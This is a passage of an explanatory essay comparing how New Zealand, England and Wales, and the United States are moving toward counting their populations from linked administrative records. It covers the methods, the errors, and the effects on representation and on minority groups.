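Statisticians start with a list of everyone who might ever have lived in New Zealand. They build it from records of births registered since 1920, visas granted since 1997 (except visitor and transit visas), and people with tax numbers. This list is the "spine" of the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database from which Stats NZ removes names. Because the files share no identity number, staff join them by statistical matching. They then attach records from schools, hospitals, benefit offices and other agencies.

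The spine includes many people who have died or emigrated, and fixed rules remove them. As in the German plan, a person needs recent "signs of life" to stay on the list, such as a tax payment, the use of a health service or a course enrolment in the two years before the reference date. Death registrations remove the dead. Border records remove short-term visitors, as well as emigrants, whose departure German registers often miss. But the rules will also remove a man who lives in New Zealand if he sleeps rough and has had no contact with a doctor, an employer or a benefit office for two years.

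The next step is to work out where each person lives. The address a person had most recently given to an agency matched their 2023 census address for 77% of people. A machine-learning model that chooses the best address from several sources raised this to 89%. It did worst with young adults, who often leave home without telling any agency. The true figures may be lower, because some of the census entries themselves came from administrative records.

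Statisticians then treat people at the same address as a household, which compounds the address errors. If the errors were independent, all four members of a family would have the right address only 63% of the time (0.89 to the fourth power). Families usually move together, so their actual figure should be higher, but the figure for flats shared by four students could easily be lower.

Finally, a statistical model has to correct for people the list misses or wrongly includes. The basic idea is to compare two lists. Suppose one list has 900 residents of a town, another has 800, and 720 people are on both. The second list contains 80% of the people on the first. If the lists are independent, it should also contain 80% of the whole town, so the town must have 1,000 residents. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list sizes divided by the number of people on both.

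Linkage errors distort this estimate. If the matching software misses 20 of the true pairs, the overlap falls to 700 and the estimate rises to 1,029. The estimate is too low when the lists are dependent, meaning that the same people tend to be missing from both. For example, people who avoid the tax office may also avoid the health service. In past censuses, the second list came from a survey in which interviewers went back to a sample of homes. Stats NZ is now preparing to use two lists built from records, but its models can so far handle only some of the known errors.

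### What the records supply

Before any such correction, the list for June 2023 was 0.9% below the official population estimate, more than the 0.5% the quality standard allows. Elsewhere in the same study, Stats NZ describes the undercount as about 2%. Every age and sex group came within 5% of the official figure, and 72% came within 1.5%, short of the 90% the standard requires. The Māori count was further off, mainly among older people. These are good results for a country without an identity number, and the records represented the population much better than the forms people returned in 2018 or 2023.

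Records can tell Stats NZ about roughly half of the subjects that the census covers.

| Subject | What linked records supply | Planned remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Age, birthplace, income, education | Data similar to the census, or better | Better data on recent migrants |
| Broad ethnic group | Totals close to the census | Better collection by agencies |
| Detailed ethnic group | Too many people under "other" or "not further defined" | More detailed questions on agencies' forms |
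| Māori descent | A value for 86% of residents | Electoral roll, past censuses, imputation |
| Households and families | Usable data, weak for movers and informal relationships | Better use of address changes and family records |
| Iwi (tribal) affiliation | No adequate source | Joint work with iwi |
| Disability, sexual identity, religion, languages | Little or nothing | Surveys |
| Housing tenure, damp and mould | Little or nothing | Annual survey |

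The ethnicity figures in the records agree well with the census for most of the 15 largest detailed groups. The main exception is that many people whom the census counts as New Zealand European appear in the records simply as European. The records also overcount Fijians. A fixed rule ranks the sources by quality and takes each person's ethnicity from the best one available, but agencies record ethnicity in different detail. The Department of Internal Affairs, which registers births, uses the most detailed categories, while the health ministry uses much broader ones.

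A Tuvaluan student, for instance, might appear in university records only as "Other Pacific Peoples". Stats NZ's program would look for her answer in the 2013 census and replace the label with "Tuvaluan". But a Tuvaluan who arrives in 2029 will have no census answer to use. Some of the quality of today's administrative data therefore comes from earlier censuses, and it will decline as those answers age.

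Stats NZ has measured the quality of its records mainly by comparing them with the census and the official population estimate. Without a full census, it will need other ways to check the records. It suggests publishing a range of uncertainty around each estimate. That would help, but the range comes from a model and will be too narrow if the model doesn't account for an important error.

### Small groups and the annual survey

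In the impact statement, Stats NZ admits that its preferred option would cause "some reductions in data accuracy, detail and coverage, especially initially". It names disabled people, small ethnic communities and rainbow communities (people of minority sexualities and genders) as groups this would affect. Its main remedy is the Census Attribute Survey, which would ask a sample of households for information missing from the records and check some of the information already there. The commentary on New Zealand Parliament's *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (2026) sets a target of 60,000 randomly chosen households a year, about 3% of the population. The impact statement had allowed for up to 5%.

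A 3% sample is large for a social survey, but in a community of 1,000 people it would reach only about 30 a year. Statisticians could pool five years of answers from about 150 people, but the figures would then be five-year averages, and yearly figures were one of the main reasons for the change.

Stats NZ therefore plans other surveys for particular groups. It will continue its disability survey and Te Kupenga, a survey of Māori wellbeing, and may add one for Pacific peoples. The disabled people's organisation DPA gave the new system tentative support in principle, but asked Stats NZ to fix the gaps. According to PMN News' *Stats NZ admits data gaps in Pacific communities*, staff have been testing the annual survey in New Plymouth, Christchurch and Ashburton.

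The Green Party's members of the parliamentary committee objected, correctly, that records can't reveal an overcrowded home with black mould. Interviewers could still ask about mould in the annual survey, but the answers wouldn't show which streets have the problem. A full census also lets researchers link almost everyone's answer about, say, gender to health and income records to see how transgender people fare. With a survey, they could do this only for the few people in the sample.

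### How a count becomes seats in Parliament

Under New Zealand's electoral law, each census triggers a review of electorate boundaries, and its figures determine the number of electorates. The Electoral Act gives the South Island 16 general electorates. Dividing the island's general electoral population by 16 gives a quota. The North Island's general electoral population and the Māori electoral population are each divided by that quota to determine how many electorates they get.

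The Māori electorates are separate seats that cover the whole country. Voters of Māori descent may enrol in one of them or in a general electorate. To calculate the Māori electoral population, the Government Statistician takes the share of enrolled Māori who have chosen the Māori roll and multiplies it by the total number of people of Māori descent, including children. The share comes from the electoral rolls and the total from the census.

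Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people are of Māori descent, half of enrolled Māori are on the Māori roll, and the quota is 70,000. The Māori electoral population is then 500,000, and dividing it by the quota gives 7.14, which rounds to seven seats. If the records missed a tenth of the people of Māori descent, the electoral population would fall to 450,000 and the result to 6.43, so there would be six seats even though no voter had changed rolls.

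The real error is likely to be much smaller. Adding the electoral roll raises the share of residents with a known answer on Māori descent to about 90%, and the remaining people were mostly born overseas. Probably few of them are Māori, apart from the children of Māori families who had moved abroad. Stats NZ has also imputed missing answers on descent since 1996. But it concedes that some users might not accept the amount of adjustment the new system would need. Members of Parliament have more reason than most to dispute an estimate, because they could lose a seat as a result.

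Annual censuses would create another problem, because under the present law each one would trigger a boundary review. The New Zealand Parliament's *Electoral (District Boundaries) Amendment Bill* (2026) would instead require a review in every second Parliament, or roughly every six years. It specifies which year's figures the Government Statistician must use, so that nobody could choose the year that suited them.

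### Iwi data and Māori data sovereignty

Tax offices and hospitals don't need to know a person's iwi, so their records rarely include it. The census was the main source of this information. Iwi use the figures to learn how many members they have, where those members live, how they are housed and how many speak te reo Māori, the Māori language. Governments use the figures when settling claims over breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Each year's survey would include about 60 members of an iwi of 2,000 people.

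Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of iwi leaders concerned with data, told Stats NZ that it feared losing information on smaller iwi. It wants the government to fund iwi to build their own capacity to collect and use data, and to explain how it will cover the gaps in the meantime. Stats NZ says it is working on this with iwi partners but has not chosen a source to replace the census.

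These requests rest on a claim to Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori. Supporters regard this data as a taonga, or treasure, and say the Treaty entitles Māori to authority over it. The Green members of the committee argued that the proposed law would leave that authority with the Crown, which holds most of the data. The bill would require the Government Statistician to engage with Māori about the census at least every three years, more often than the present five-yearly cycle, but the Statistician would still make the decision.

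Data from a full census also belongs to the Crown, and Stats NZ acknowledges that the census never met all the needs of iwi. The claim to sovereignty therefore does not by itself favour keeping the full census. Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 800 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs, saw possible benefits in the new approach but was not ready to give up the in-person census.

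The Labour members' dissent contains a better argument for the form. The members reported submitters' fears that the new model could undercount Māori "in a way that is harder to see and therefore harder to challenge". In a census, Stats NZ can see which homes did not return a form and send someone to visit them, but there may be no such sign when linked records omit somebody. People can ask an agency to correct its file, but they have no obvious way to find out whether the signs-of-life rules have left them out, or which ethnicity the ranking of sources has given them.

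### Whether to hold one last full census

Shane Reti, the minister who announced the change, said that relying on a single census day was "no longer financially viable". Stats NZ also argues that using records is less vulnerable to floods and earthquakes than a census, spares people from giving the same information again, and provides figures every year. With yearly figures, a growing town would no longer have to plan its schools from four-year-old answers.

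Many critics accepted that the census should change but thought the timetable was too fast. In 2024 Stats NZ set up an independent panel to compare five options. According to NZCTU (2026), the federation of trade unions, the panel recommended holding a last full census in 2028 and using records and a continuous survey from 2033. The civil liberties council's *Submission* (NZCCL) adds that in September 2024 the panel refused a request to change its view. A month later the Government Statistician decided in principle to use records for the next census, according to Stats NZ's *Approach to future census and next steps* (2024). However, the Statistician moved the full results to 2030, partly to give agencies time to improve their data.

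The panel was open to the change. All five of its options were versions of it, and the panel could not recommend repeating the 2023 approach, as the civil liberties council also complained.

The statisticians Haslett and Seber called the system "largely untried" in *The New Zealand Census guided vital economic and social planning*, and considered the change premature without more independent scrutiny. The blogger David Farrar doubted that Stats NZ's difficulty in running a good census was a reason to abolish the census, and preferred to improve Stats NZ. British statisticians had just reversed a similar plan for England and Wales.

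One more full census, in 2028, would have let Stats NZ run the whole new system beside the old one and measure the differences, including for small groups. Stats NZ has already compared the records with the 2023 census, but the annual survey did not exist then and the new estimation models were unfinished. It is hard to say whether a fuller test was worth up to NZ$400 million, because the impact statement gave no dollar costs for the options. The panel that reviewed the statement complained that this made it difficult to compare the new system with a low-cost full census in 2028, with little follow-up of people who didn't answer.

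Public consultation also left the matter unsettled. Half of respondents in 2024 supported a change and another 15% were neutral, which Stats NZ combined and reported as about two-thirds supportive or neutral. But it had asked about the general direction before anyone could say exactly what the new census would contain. Len Cook, a former Government Statistician, told the parliamentary committee in 2026 that its hearings had been one of the few real chances for outsiders to test the proposal.

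### The bill and the 2028 deadline

The government introduced the census bill in March 2026, together with the electoral bill. It would replace the duty to take a census every five years with a duty to publish census statistics every year, from the 2030/31 financial year. The Government Statistician could collect the data by any lawful means, so the law would no longer rest on the assumption that everyone gets a form. The bill would also repeal the special penalties for not taking part. Stats NZ's disclosure statement (New Zealand Government, 2026) argues that a duty to publish is stronger than a duty to collect. However, the new duty would guarantee published figures without guaranteeing any household the chance to answer for itself.

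The Justice Committee received 177 submissions, many of which asked for an independent review before the change went ahead. Stats NZ promised an outside panel to assess the data and methods, but the panel would not reconsider the decision to use records. The committee's majority accepted this and recommended passing the bill, while urging the panel to report to Parliament every quarter. Labour and the Greens dissented. Labour wanted an independent review and costing first, and the Greens wanted at least one more full census, in 2028.

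Their opposition mattered because New Zealand's rules on electorate boundaries have special legal protection. Stats NZ's *Proposals for amending the Data and Statistics Act* (2025) had warned the minister that changing the effect of those rules requires the votes of 75% of Parliament's members or a majority in a referendum. The government could not reach 75% without Labour. In August, interest.co.nz's *Government census changes on hold after Labour pulls support* (2026) reported that the reform was on hold. Parliament's page for the census bill showed it at the second-reading stage that month, with several steps left. There is no sign that it went further before the election, and a new Parliament has to vote to revive any bill left over from the old one.

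Even after the election, the other parties still cannot change the protected rules without Labour's support. Labour has 36 of the 130 seats, according to *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026). A change would take 98 votes, and all the other parties together have 94.

Labour may not be able to save the full census, however, because a government could get much of what it wanted without Labour's votes. In the 2025 briefing, Stats NZ described a smaller bill that would only postpone the next census to 2030 and keep the five-year cycle. Officials thought it highly unlikely that this bill would need a 75% majority, since Parliament had postponed the 2011 census after the Christchurch earthquake with an ordinary one. The Government Statistician, who already decides how to take the census, could then build the 2030 census from records. Stats NZ conceded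 that this route would be less transparent, and a court might have to decide whether a count without a form for everyone still qualifies as a census under the existing Act.

For now the deadline stands. *We may have a census after all* (Farrar, 2026) quotes a report in The Post that Stats NZ had indicated it would be too late to run a conventional census in 2028 if the bill failed. The civil liberties council says it repeatedly asked for evidence of this and got none. In August, interest.co.nz's *Despite funding concerns, Statistics NZ is expected to carry out a 2028* (2026) reported that a former Government Statistician thinks a conventional census can still be run in 2028 if Stats NZ manages costs "quite brutally".

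On 27 August 2026, the New Zealand Government's *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (2026) announced the start of the Admin Data Improvement Plan. Over three years, agencies such as the Department of Internal Affairs are to make their data more complete, accurate and timely, including data on where people live, their occupation and their ethnicity. Better records would be useful however New Zealand holds its next census, since the last two censuses needed records to fill gaps.

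Better records also require asking people more questions. A clinic, for example, has to ask a patient her ethnicity. She may answer less freely there than on a confidential census form, and she may not know that her answer will also be used to count the population. Stats NZ accepts that some questions, such as those about sexual identity, would often be out of place in such settings.

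## England and Wales: a plan to drop the census, reversed

In June 2025, when New Zealand announced the end of its full census, the UK Statistics Authority (2025) recommended keeping one in England and Wales. The authority oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which had spent about a decade working towards a population count that didn't need a census form. The government set that direction in 2014, when it said that censuses after 2021 should use "other sources of data", according to ONS's *The future of population and migration statistics in England and Wales* (2023).

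Low response was much less of a problem than in New Zealand. In 2021, 97% of households in England and Wales completed the form, including at least 88% in every local authority. The main argument for change was that census figures go out of date.

### Yearly estimates from records

In June 2023 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) proposed publishing annual population figures based mainly on tax, benefit, health and visa records, with surveys to fill gaps in the records. These figures could replace the ten-yearly census and could also include income, which the census does not cover.

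ONS first links the records, using fixed rules and statistical matching, and then applies further rules to decide who lives in the country and where. This produces a list with one entry per person, giving age, sex and area but no name. Like New Zealand's list, it wrongly includes some people and misses others, so ONS does not simply count the entries. It feeds them into a statistical model, the Dynamic Population Model, together with data on births, deaths and moves. The model relies on a simple sum:

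population this year = population last year + births − deaths + arrivals − departures

The sum and the list usually give different answers, and the model gives more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. In an invented example, the sum gives a town 100,000 residents with a standard error of 1,000, and the list, after a correction for coverage, gives 103,000 with a standard error of 2,000. Weighting each figure by the inverse square of its standard error makes the first count four times as much as the second, so the combined estimate is 100,600. The real model does something similar for every age, sex and local authority.

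ONS had already stopped estimating migration by asking travellers how long they intended to stay. Its newer estimates use records of what people did, such as their journeys in and out of the country. The authority says the 2021 census showed the newer estimates to be better. Asking was the weaker method here because people's plans change.

### What users feared losing

ONS consulted on the plan from June to October 2023 and received 706 responses. Individuals sent 366, local governments 147, charities 52 and central government departments 34, according to ONS's *Future of population and migration statistics in England and Wales* (2025). The remaining 107 came mostly from other public bodies, businesses, academics and religious groups.

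Most respondents said the plan met all (159) or some (426) of their needs, while 84 said it met none. Answers to three other tick-box questions were more mixed.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are your current information needs better met? | 356 | 299 | Not offered | 51 |
| Do the proposed geographic breakdowns meet your needs? | 169 | 190 | 143 | 204 |
| Would less detail on characteristics still meet your needs? | 91 | 214 | 189 | 212 |

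The last two rows understate support for the plan because the 159 people whose needs were all met were told to skip both questions. If all of them had accepted less detail, the last row would show 250 in favour and 214 against.

The stronger objections came in the written answers. ONS planned to publish most characteristics for whole local authorities and only some for smaller areas. Councils wanted this data for neighbourhoods of about 1,000 to 3,000 people, the level at which they look for pockets of deprivation and plan services. According to one local government response, census-based population figures influence about £6.5 billion of grants to London's local authorities.

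Respondents also listed subjects that the records cover badly or not at all, including unpaid care, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The Welsh government wants a million Welsh speakers by 2050, and respondents said only the census shows whether parents pass the language on to their children. A charity complained that the proposed methods could distinguish just 19 ethnic groups, compared with 287 in census returns. Another pointed out that the NHS data dictionary has no category for Roma, so the health service could not aim messages at them during the pandemic.

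ONS collects census data itself, but other departments control the records, which also worried respondents. A department might stop collecting an item or change its definition, and respondents saw no central way to hold it accountable for the quality of its data. ONS's experience supports their concern. A 2017 law gave it clearer legal routes to other departments' data, but the authority admits that agreed supplies "are interrupted too often" and that some data arrive unusable.

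ONS used Government Internal Audit Agency software that picks out recurring words and phrases to help sort the written answers. Analysts then assigned themes to each response, and other analysts checked their interpretations.

### Why the authority kept the form

The authority had promised to judge any plan partly on whether users thought it met their core needs. ONS found widespread support for using more administrative data, but most respondents were not convinced that the data could fully replace a census. Many wanted to keep the option of a census in case the records proved inadequate.

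Statisticians had similar doubts. The Royal Statistical Society broadly supported replacing the census but raised six concerns, including whether departments would share data reliably (*The future of the census*). In *UK Census 2031*, the society's chief executive, Cumbers, recalls that users made their demand for a survey clear at the 2025 UK Statistics Assembly. A committee on inclusive data warned that ONS's plan for checking its records without a census was still at an early stage.

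The authority concluded that the time was "not yet ripe" to give up the census questionnaire. It recommended a compulsory questionnaire for the whole population in 2031, which the government commissioned on 15 July 2025, according to an ONS notice (2025). The authority also asked the UK and Welsh governments to commit to a reliable supply of records, because it wanted work on estimates based on administrative records to continue.

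### The 2031 census as a check on the records

ONS is still meant to produce an "administrative-based census" every year and add topics as the data improve. In December 2024 it gave accredited researchers access to a first dataset, which covers age and sex for small areas. By 2031 it should be able to compare several years of these estimates with the answers on census forms. The independent panel that reviews its methods calls the 2031 census "a very important checkpoint".

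The simplest comparison is between totals. If the records showed 5,200 men in their early twenties in a city and the census estimate was 4,800, statisticians might suspect that students had moved away without telling their doctors. Linking the two sources person by person would help them identify who was missing from each. The authority also wants a special effort in the census to reach groups that records cover poorly, which should show where the records are weakest.

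The census can also correct errors that have built up in population estimates. An estimate that drifted upwards by 0.3% a year would be about 3% too high after ten years, or 9,000 people in a city of 300,000. Germany's running estimate had also drifted upwards before its 2022 census.

However, the check won't be fully independent, because ONS plans to use administrative data to support the collection and improve the quality of the 2031 census. The same people may also be missing from both sources, as with New Zealand's two lists.

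The authority hopes that administrative data might one day replace the census form. If the records closely match the 2031 census, the case for replacing it would be stronger, but if ONS then dropped the census, it would face New Zealand's problem of having no later census to check the records against. The methods panel advised ONS to prepare a fallback in case the supply or quality of the records proves inadequate.

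### Choosing which questions to ask

For the 2031 census, ONS is deciding topic by topic whether to ask a question or use records. It consulted on the content of the census from October 2025 to February 2026 and received 722 responses (ONS, 2026). Analysts score the evidence for each topic from 0 to 10 on several criteria, then weight the scores by importance.

In its later summary of the results, ONS sorts the topics into five groups. It will ask about the first group in the census, drop the second, and explore developing a question for the third. It may use administrative data for the fourth and fifth, with a census question as the fallback only for the fourth. This is more sensible than choosing either forms or records for every topic, provided that ONS establishes whether the records are good enough before it leaves a question off the form. Parliament will confirm the final questionnaire.

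Some census questions, such as ethnicity, are hard to replace with linked records, because an agency's file can show how people describe themselves only if the agency asks them. A separate consultation by the Government Statistical Service (2025) asked whether people needed more tick-box options for ethnicity. It received requests for over 180 additional groups, far more than a form can hold. *Burnham backs black English and Asian English options on census* (James and Price, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, signalled support for those two options in November 2026.

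### What the public accepts

The authority describes the public as "broadly accepting" of data sharing and linkage, based on research from 2014 to 2025. The earliest official study was a public dialogue on administrative data that Ipsos MORI (2014) ran for ONS and a research council.

In a more recent survey, which the National Centre for Social Research carried out for ONS in March 2025, people's answers depended heavily on the question. ONS reports that 88% of respondents thought the use of health data benefited society, and only 29% had concerns about sharing their health information to produce statistics. Yet 70% were uncomfortable sharing their diagnoses, treatment and medical records. Many people probably accept published totals that identify nobody but dislike handing over the records behind them. That discomfort matters because linkage needs records about individuals, even if statisticians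 remove the names afterwards.

Trust in ONS also varies with education. In a 2023 survey, 87% of respondents trusted it, including 93% of graduates and 68% of people without qualifications. People from ethnic minorities and people with long-term health conditions were more worried about sharing sensitive data. In focus groups on health data, participants wanted to choose whether and how officials used their data, or to have clearer consent processes if they couldn't choose. A compulsory census doesn't offer much choice either, but people can at least see the questions.

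The authority notes that people increasingly assume government bodies already share and link data widely, but that assumption is weak evidence of consent. Some of the 18-to-24-year-olds in ONS's discussions saw little harm in sharing a bit more because so much was already available, which sounds more like resignation than approval.

People can become more comfortable with a proposal when someone explains it to them. *National Data Library report research into public attitudes towards government data sharing*, from DSIT, the British technology ministry, describes discussions in early 2025 about a possible service giving access to data held across government. Participants were broadly open to the idea once they heard how it would work. Most people whose records ONS links will never attend such a discussion. The privacy campaigners medConfidential (2024) quote Ian Diamond, then the National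 Statistician, as saying in 2021 that there was "no god given right for us to have data". They ask where an interested citizen can find out what happens to the data.

NHS England's engagement exercise on linking health data with other records found that support was "never unconditional", according to DARE UK. Research by the Office for Statistics Regulation and a research partnership found that people wanted more say in what counts as a good use of their data.

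### Who was asked about ending the census

ONS invited "all users" of its statistics to answer the 2023 consultation, and most respondents were users. Of the 706 respondents, 318 had used ONS statistics daily or a few times a week in the past year, and only 24 had not used them at all. Just over half were individuals, but ONS describes them as people who used the data out of personal interest or to research family history. Some feared that their descendants would not be able to look them up in a hundred years.

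Respondents included Carers UK, the Council of Somali Organisations, and Friends, Families and Travellers, which could all speak for people whom records describe badly. But the questionnaire asked respondents what statistics they needed, not whether they minded ONS linking their records or would rather fill in a form.

The authority relied on focus groups and surveys to learn the views of the people counted. It says its focus groups accepted the administrative approach, so it might well have dropped the census if it had gone by those alone. It kept the census largely because councils, charities and researchers needed the answers. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show whether the public would rather answer a census or be counted from records.

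Publishing a questionnaire is not enough to reach the public. In SCADR's *Public attitudes on data sharing*, Scottish researchers note that not everyone can take part equally in public panels. They instead held seven focus groups with 41 people who received benefits, and asked them about specific ways of sharing their data. The subject also affects how many people respond. The consultation on ethnicity options drew 1,320 responses from individuals, more than three times as many as the consultation on replacing the census. Campaigns may account for some of these, but many people evidently care how an official form describes them.

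## The United States: linking records to decide who counts for representation

British and New Zealand statisticians hoped to count the whole population from linked records. The US government plans to keep the census form, but it has proposed leaving millions of residents out of the totals that determine political representation. It may use linked records to identify those residents.

### How a count becomes House seats

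The US Constitution requires a census every ten years to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. This is called apportionment. It also affects presidential elections, because a state's votes in the Electoral College equal its House seats plus its two senators. The House has 435 seats. Each of the 50 states receives one, and the other 385 go one at a time to the state with the highest priority value:

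priority value = population / √(n × (n + 1))

A state's priority value for its next House seat is its population divided by √(n(n + 1)), where n is the number of seats it already has. When the last seat came up after the 2020 census, Minnesota had 5,709,752 people and seven seats, for a priority value of 762,998. New York had 20,215,751 people and 26 seats, for a value of 762,994. Minnesota won the seat, but 89 more people in New York would have moved it there, and ordinary census errors are much larger than that.

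### Records for households that do not reply

The Census Bureau first asks households to respond online, by phone or on paper, then sends census takers to addresses that don't respond. It then uses other agencies' records. *2030 Census* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says that the Bureau counted roughly 450,000 non-responding households in 2020 using tax files and other records. Records such as undeliverable-mail notices also helped it avoid unnecessary visits to 13% of non-responding addresses. As a last resort, the Bureau filled remaining gaps with data from nearby homes.

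To use a tax record, the Bureau has to link it to a person and an address. It finds the person mostly by statistically matching the record against a reference file built mainly from Social Security records. Other statistical models then estimate whether the people in the records live at the address. Nobody in these households agrees to this use of their records, but they have already had several chances to answer for themselves.

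For 2030, the Bureau plans to use records earlier and more often. It also wants to use machine learning to detect new and demolished buildings in satellite images, so it can update its address list with much less fieldwork. In 2010, about 150,000 temporary workers checked 145 million addresses on foot. In 2020, 32,000 workers checked 53.5 million, and in 2030 such visits should be rare. The Bureau has good reason to save money, since the cost of the census rose from $45 per household in 1990 to about $99 in 2020, adjusted for inflation. But if the software misses a garage that has been converted into a home, the family living there may never receive an invitation to respond. Local governments will be able to review the address list in 2027.

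The Bureau also cut back its 2026 field test so much that GAO thinks the test will not show whether some of the planned features work, according to the Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026).

All of these uses of records help the census count people it might otherwise miss or put in the wrong place. The dispute over citizenship began when officials wanted to sort the people they had counted.

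### The Bureau's comparison of asking and linking

In December 2017 the Justice Department asked the Census Bureau for citizenship data for every census block, the smallest area in the census. It said it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Bureau already asked about citizenship in the American Community Survey, but that survey samples too few households to give reliable figures for single blocks.

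John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, sent Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross a comparison of three options in January 2018. His team analysed a fourth at the department's request that March.

| Option | Source of citizenship data | What the Bureau's scientists expected |
|---|---|---|
| A | The existing sample survey | No change in cost or response |
| B | A question on every census form | Fewer replies, at least $27.5 million in extra costs, less accurate citizenship data |
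| C | Linked records, with no new question | The best citizenship data, at little extra cost and with no harm to response |
| D | A question and linked records | The same harm to response as B, and worse citizenship data than C |

To estimate how much a citizenship question would lower response rates, the scientists compared the same households' responses to the 2010 census, which did not ask about citizenship, and the American Community Survey, which did. Fewer households replied to the survey, and the drop was 5.1 percentage points larger among those with at least one noncitizen than among other households. The survey asks dozens of other questions, so the one about citizenship may not explain the whole difference.

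The scientists also doubted that people would answer accurately. About 30% of the people listed as noncitizens in federal records had said in the survey that they were citizens. Some had probably become citizens since an agency last updated its file, but the scientists thought the records were generally more reliable because people usually have to show documents to an agency.

Asking people about their citizenship as well as linking records would produce worse data than linking alone. The Bureau expected to find a citizenship record for about 295 million of 330 million people, and to estimate the status of the other 35 million with a statistical model. If it also asked the question, about 22 million of the people without a record would answer it, leaving roughly 14 million to model. But fewer households would reply on their own, so census takers would have to collect more names and birth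 dates at the door, sometimes from neighbours. These details are less accurate and so harder to link. Many noncitizens without a record would also say they were citizens.

Abowd warned in his memo that a citizenship question carried "major potential quality and cost disruptions", which House Oversight Democrats (2026) quoted in a letter to the Bureau. His case for linking records instead of asking was strong for the stated purpose, because the Justice Department wanted statistics about areas. A mistake about one person would have changed a table slightly without harming that person.

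### The Supreme Court and the order to gather records

Ross chose option D anyway, and New York and other states sued. In June 2019 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a citizenship question. A narrow majority also thought Ross could reasonably prefer people's answers over a model's estimates, since nobody knew how accurate either would be. But a different majority blocked the question because it found his voting-rights explanation "contrived" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Ross had wanted the question months before the Justice Department asked for it.

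Two weeks later President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the Bureau their citizenship records, which was close to what Abowd had recommended. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees immigration, planned to send its data. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says in *The Census and Privacy* that it asked Congress to suspend the transfer.

In July 2020 Trump also directed officials to use the records to subtract immigrants without legal status from the apportionment totals. The Supreme Court threw out a challenge that December because it came too early, without deciding whether the plan was lawful, as The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, notes. The Bureau did not finish the figures before Trump left office. President Biden ended the collection of citizenship records in January 2021, and Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

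Within about a year, the government went from gathering records for statistics to planning to use them to decide who was represented. Purpose limitation is supposed to prevent this kind of change. An immigrant who had given her details to DHS for a visa would have had no say in either use.

### The rule proposed in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 the Bureau published a proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). It would count only US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders) for apportionment, excluding refugees, foreign students, temporary workers and people without legal status. The rule would also treat tax records as evidence of where a person lives, and ban questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the census form.

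The government's constitutional argument starts from the words "in each State". Since 1790 the census has counted people in the state of their "usual residence". In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court said this term could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place", and let the Census Bureau count federal staff stationed abroad in their home states. The government now argues that noncitizens without green cards lack such a tie and "are not true inhabitants", as quoted by News From The States. The Florida Attorney General had petitioned the Bureau for a similar rule.

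Opponents reply that the Fourteenth Amendment bases apportionment on "the whole number of persons in each State". House Oversight Democrats point out that the Amendment explicitly excludes only one group, "Indians not taxed", and that Congress has passed many immigration laws without ever removing noncitizens from the count. *Franklin* concerned people temporarily away from home, so it does not obviously allow the Bureau to leave out someone who has lived in Houston for twenty years. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, adds that refugees may be as settled as green-card holders, and the proposal invites comments on which other statuses are "materially similar". No census has ever left out residents because of their immigration status, so precedent supports the opponents' case, but the Supreme Court has yet to rule on the question.

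Some supporters of the change object to making it by regulation. The Daily Signal argues that Congress should pass a law instead, because a new president could rewrite a regulation every four years and move the seats again.

News From The States puts the unauthorised population, including people with some limited legal status, at more than 15.8 million, or about the population of 21 average House districts. Excluding them from the count would move far fewer than 21 seats between states, because every state would lose some people and only the differences between states matter. MALDEF expects Arizona, California, Florida, Illinois and Texas to be among the states that lose seats.

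The ban on race questions would end a practice that dates from the first census. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports fears that officials would lose data they need to draw voting districts and enforce anti-discrimination law. The Bureau argues that the count should be "colorblind". Analysts could still estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, but the tables they use come from past census answers and would become outdated, as New Zealand's ethnicity data will.

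### Tax records as proof of residence

Under the proposal, a person's usual residence "should be consistent with, and evidenced by, their tax records". *Why Seemingly Arcane Process Changes to the Decennial Census Would be Catastrophic* (Anand, Jarosz and Dick, 2026) quotes and criticises this clause. The proposal would also define usual residence as the place where the person "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between 3 January and 1 April.

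These two tests can give different results. Suppose a retired couple live in Michigan from April to December and spend the winter in Florida. They file their taxes from Michigan but spend nearly all of the 89 days in Florida. The Bureau would currently count them in Michigan, where they live and sleep most of the time. Anand and colleagues expect the new period to shift counted population from cold northern states to the south.

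Six former directors and acting directors of the Bureau, who served under presidents of both parties, oppose the rule. Their letter, the Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule* (2026), sets out several problems with tax records:

- Many people, especially children, do not appear in them.
- The address may be a post-office box, a business or a tax preparer's office.
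- Some returns arrive too late. In a simulation for 2020, 3.7 million returns covering 5.2 million people were not available in time for the state totals.
- Linkage fails for some records. In a 2023 report, the Bureau could not link nearly 6 million records from the tax service, about 2.7% of the total.

The late returns are hard to avoid because the U.S. Code (2020) requires the state totals within nine months of census day, and taxpayers can get extensions until October.

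The directors want the Bureau to keep using tax data as one source among several. They recommend that a conflict between a tax record and a census answer lead to further review, "not the rejection of a census response". Their recommendation is close to Germany's draft, which provides for asking people when their records disagree. The American proposal, however, could let a record overrule an answer the person has already given.

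The Coalition on Human Needs' *Proposed Census Rule Could Leave 38 Million Low-Income People Uncounted* (2026) estimates a much larger undercount. The undercount would be that large only if the Bureau refused to count people without tax records, and the clause on tax records doesn't specify how the Bureau would treat them.

### Linking people to their legal status

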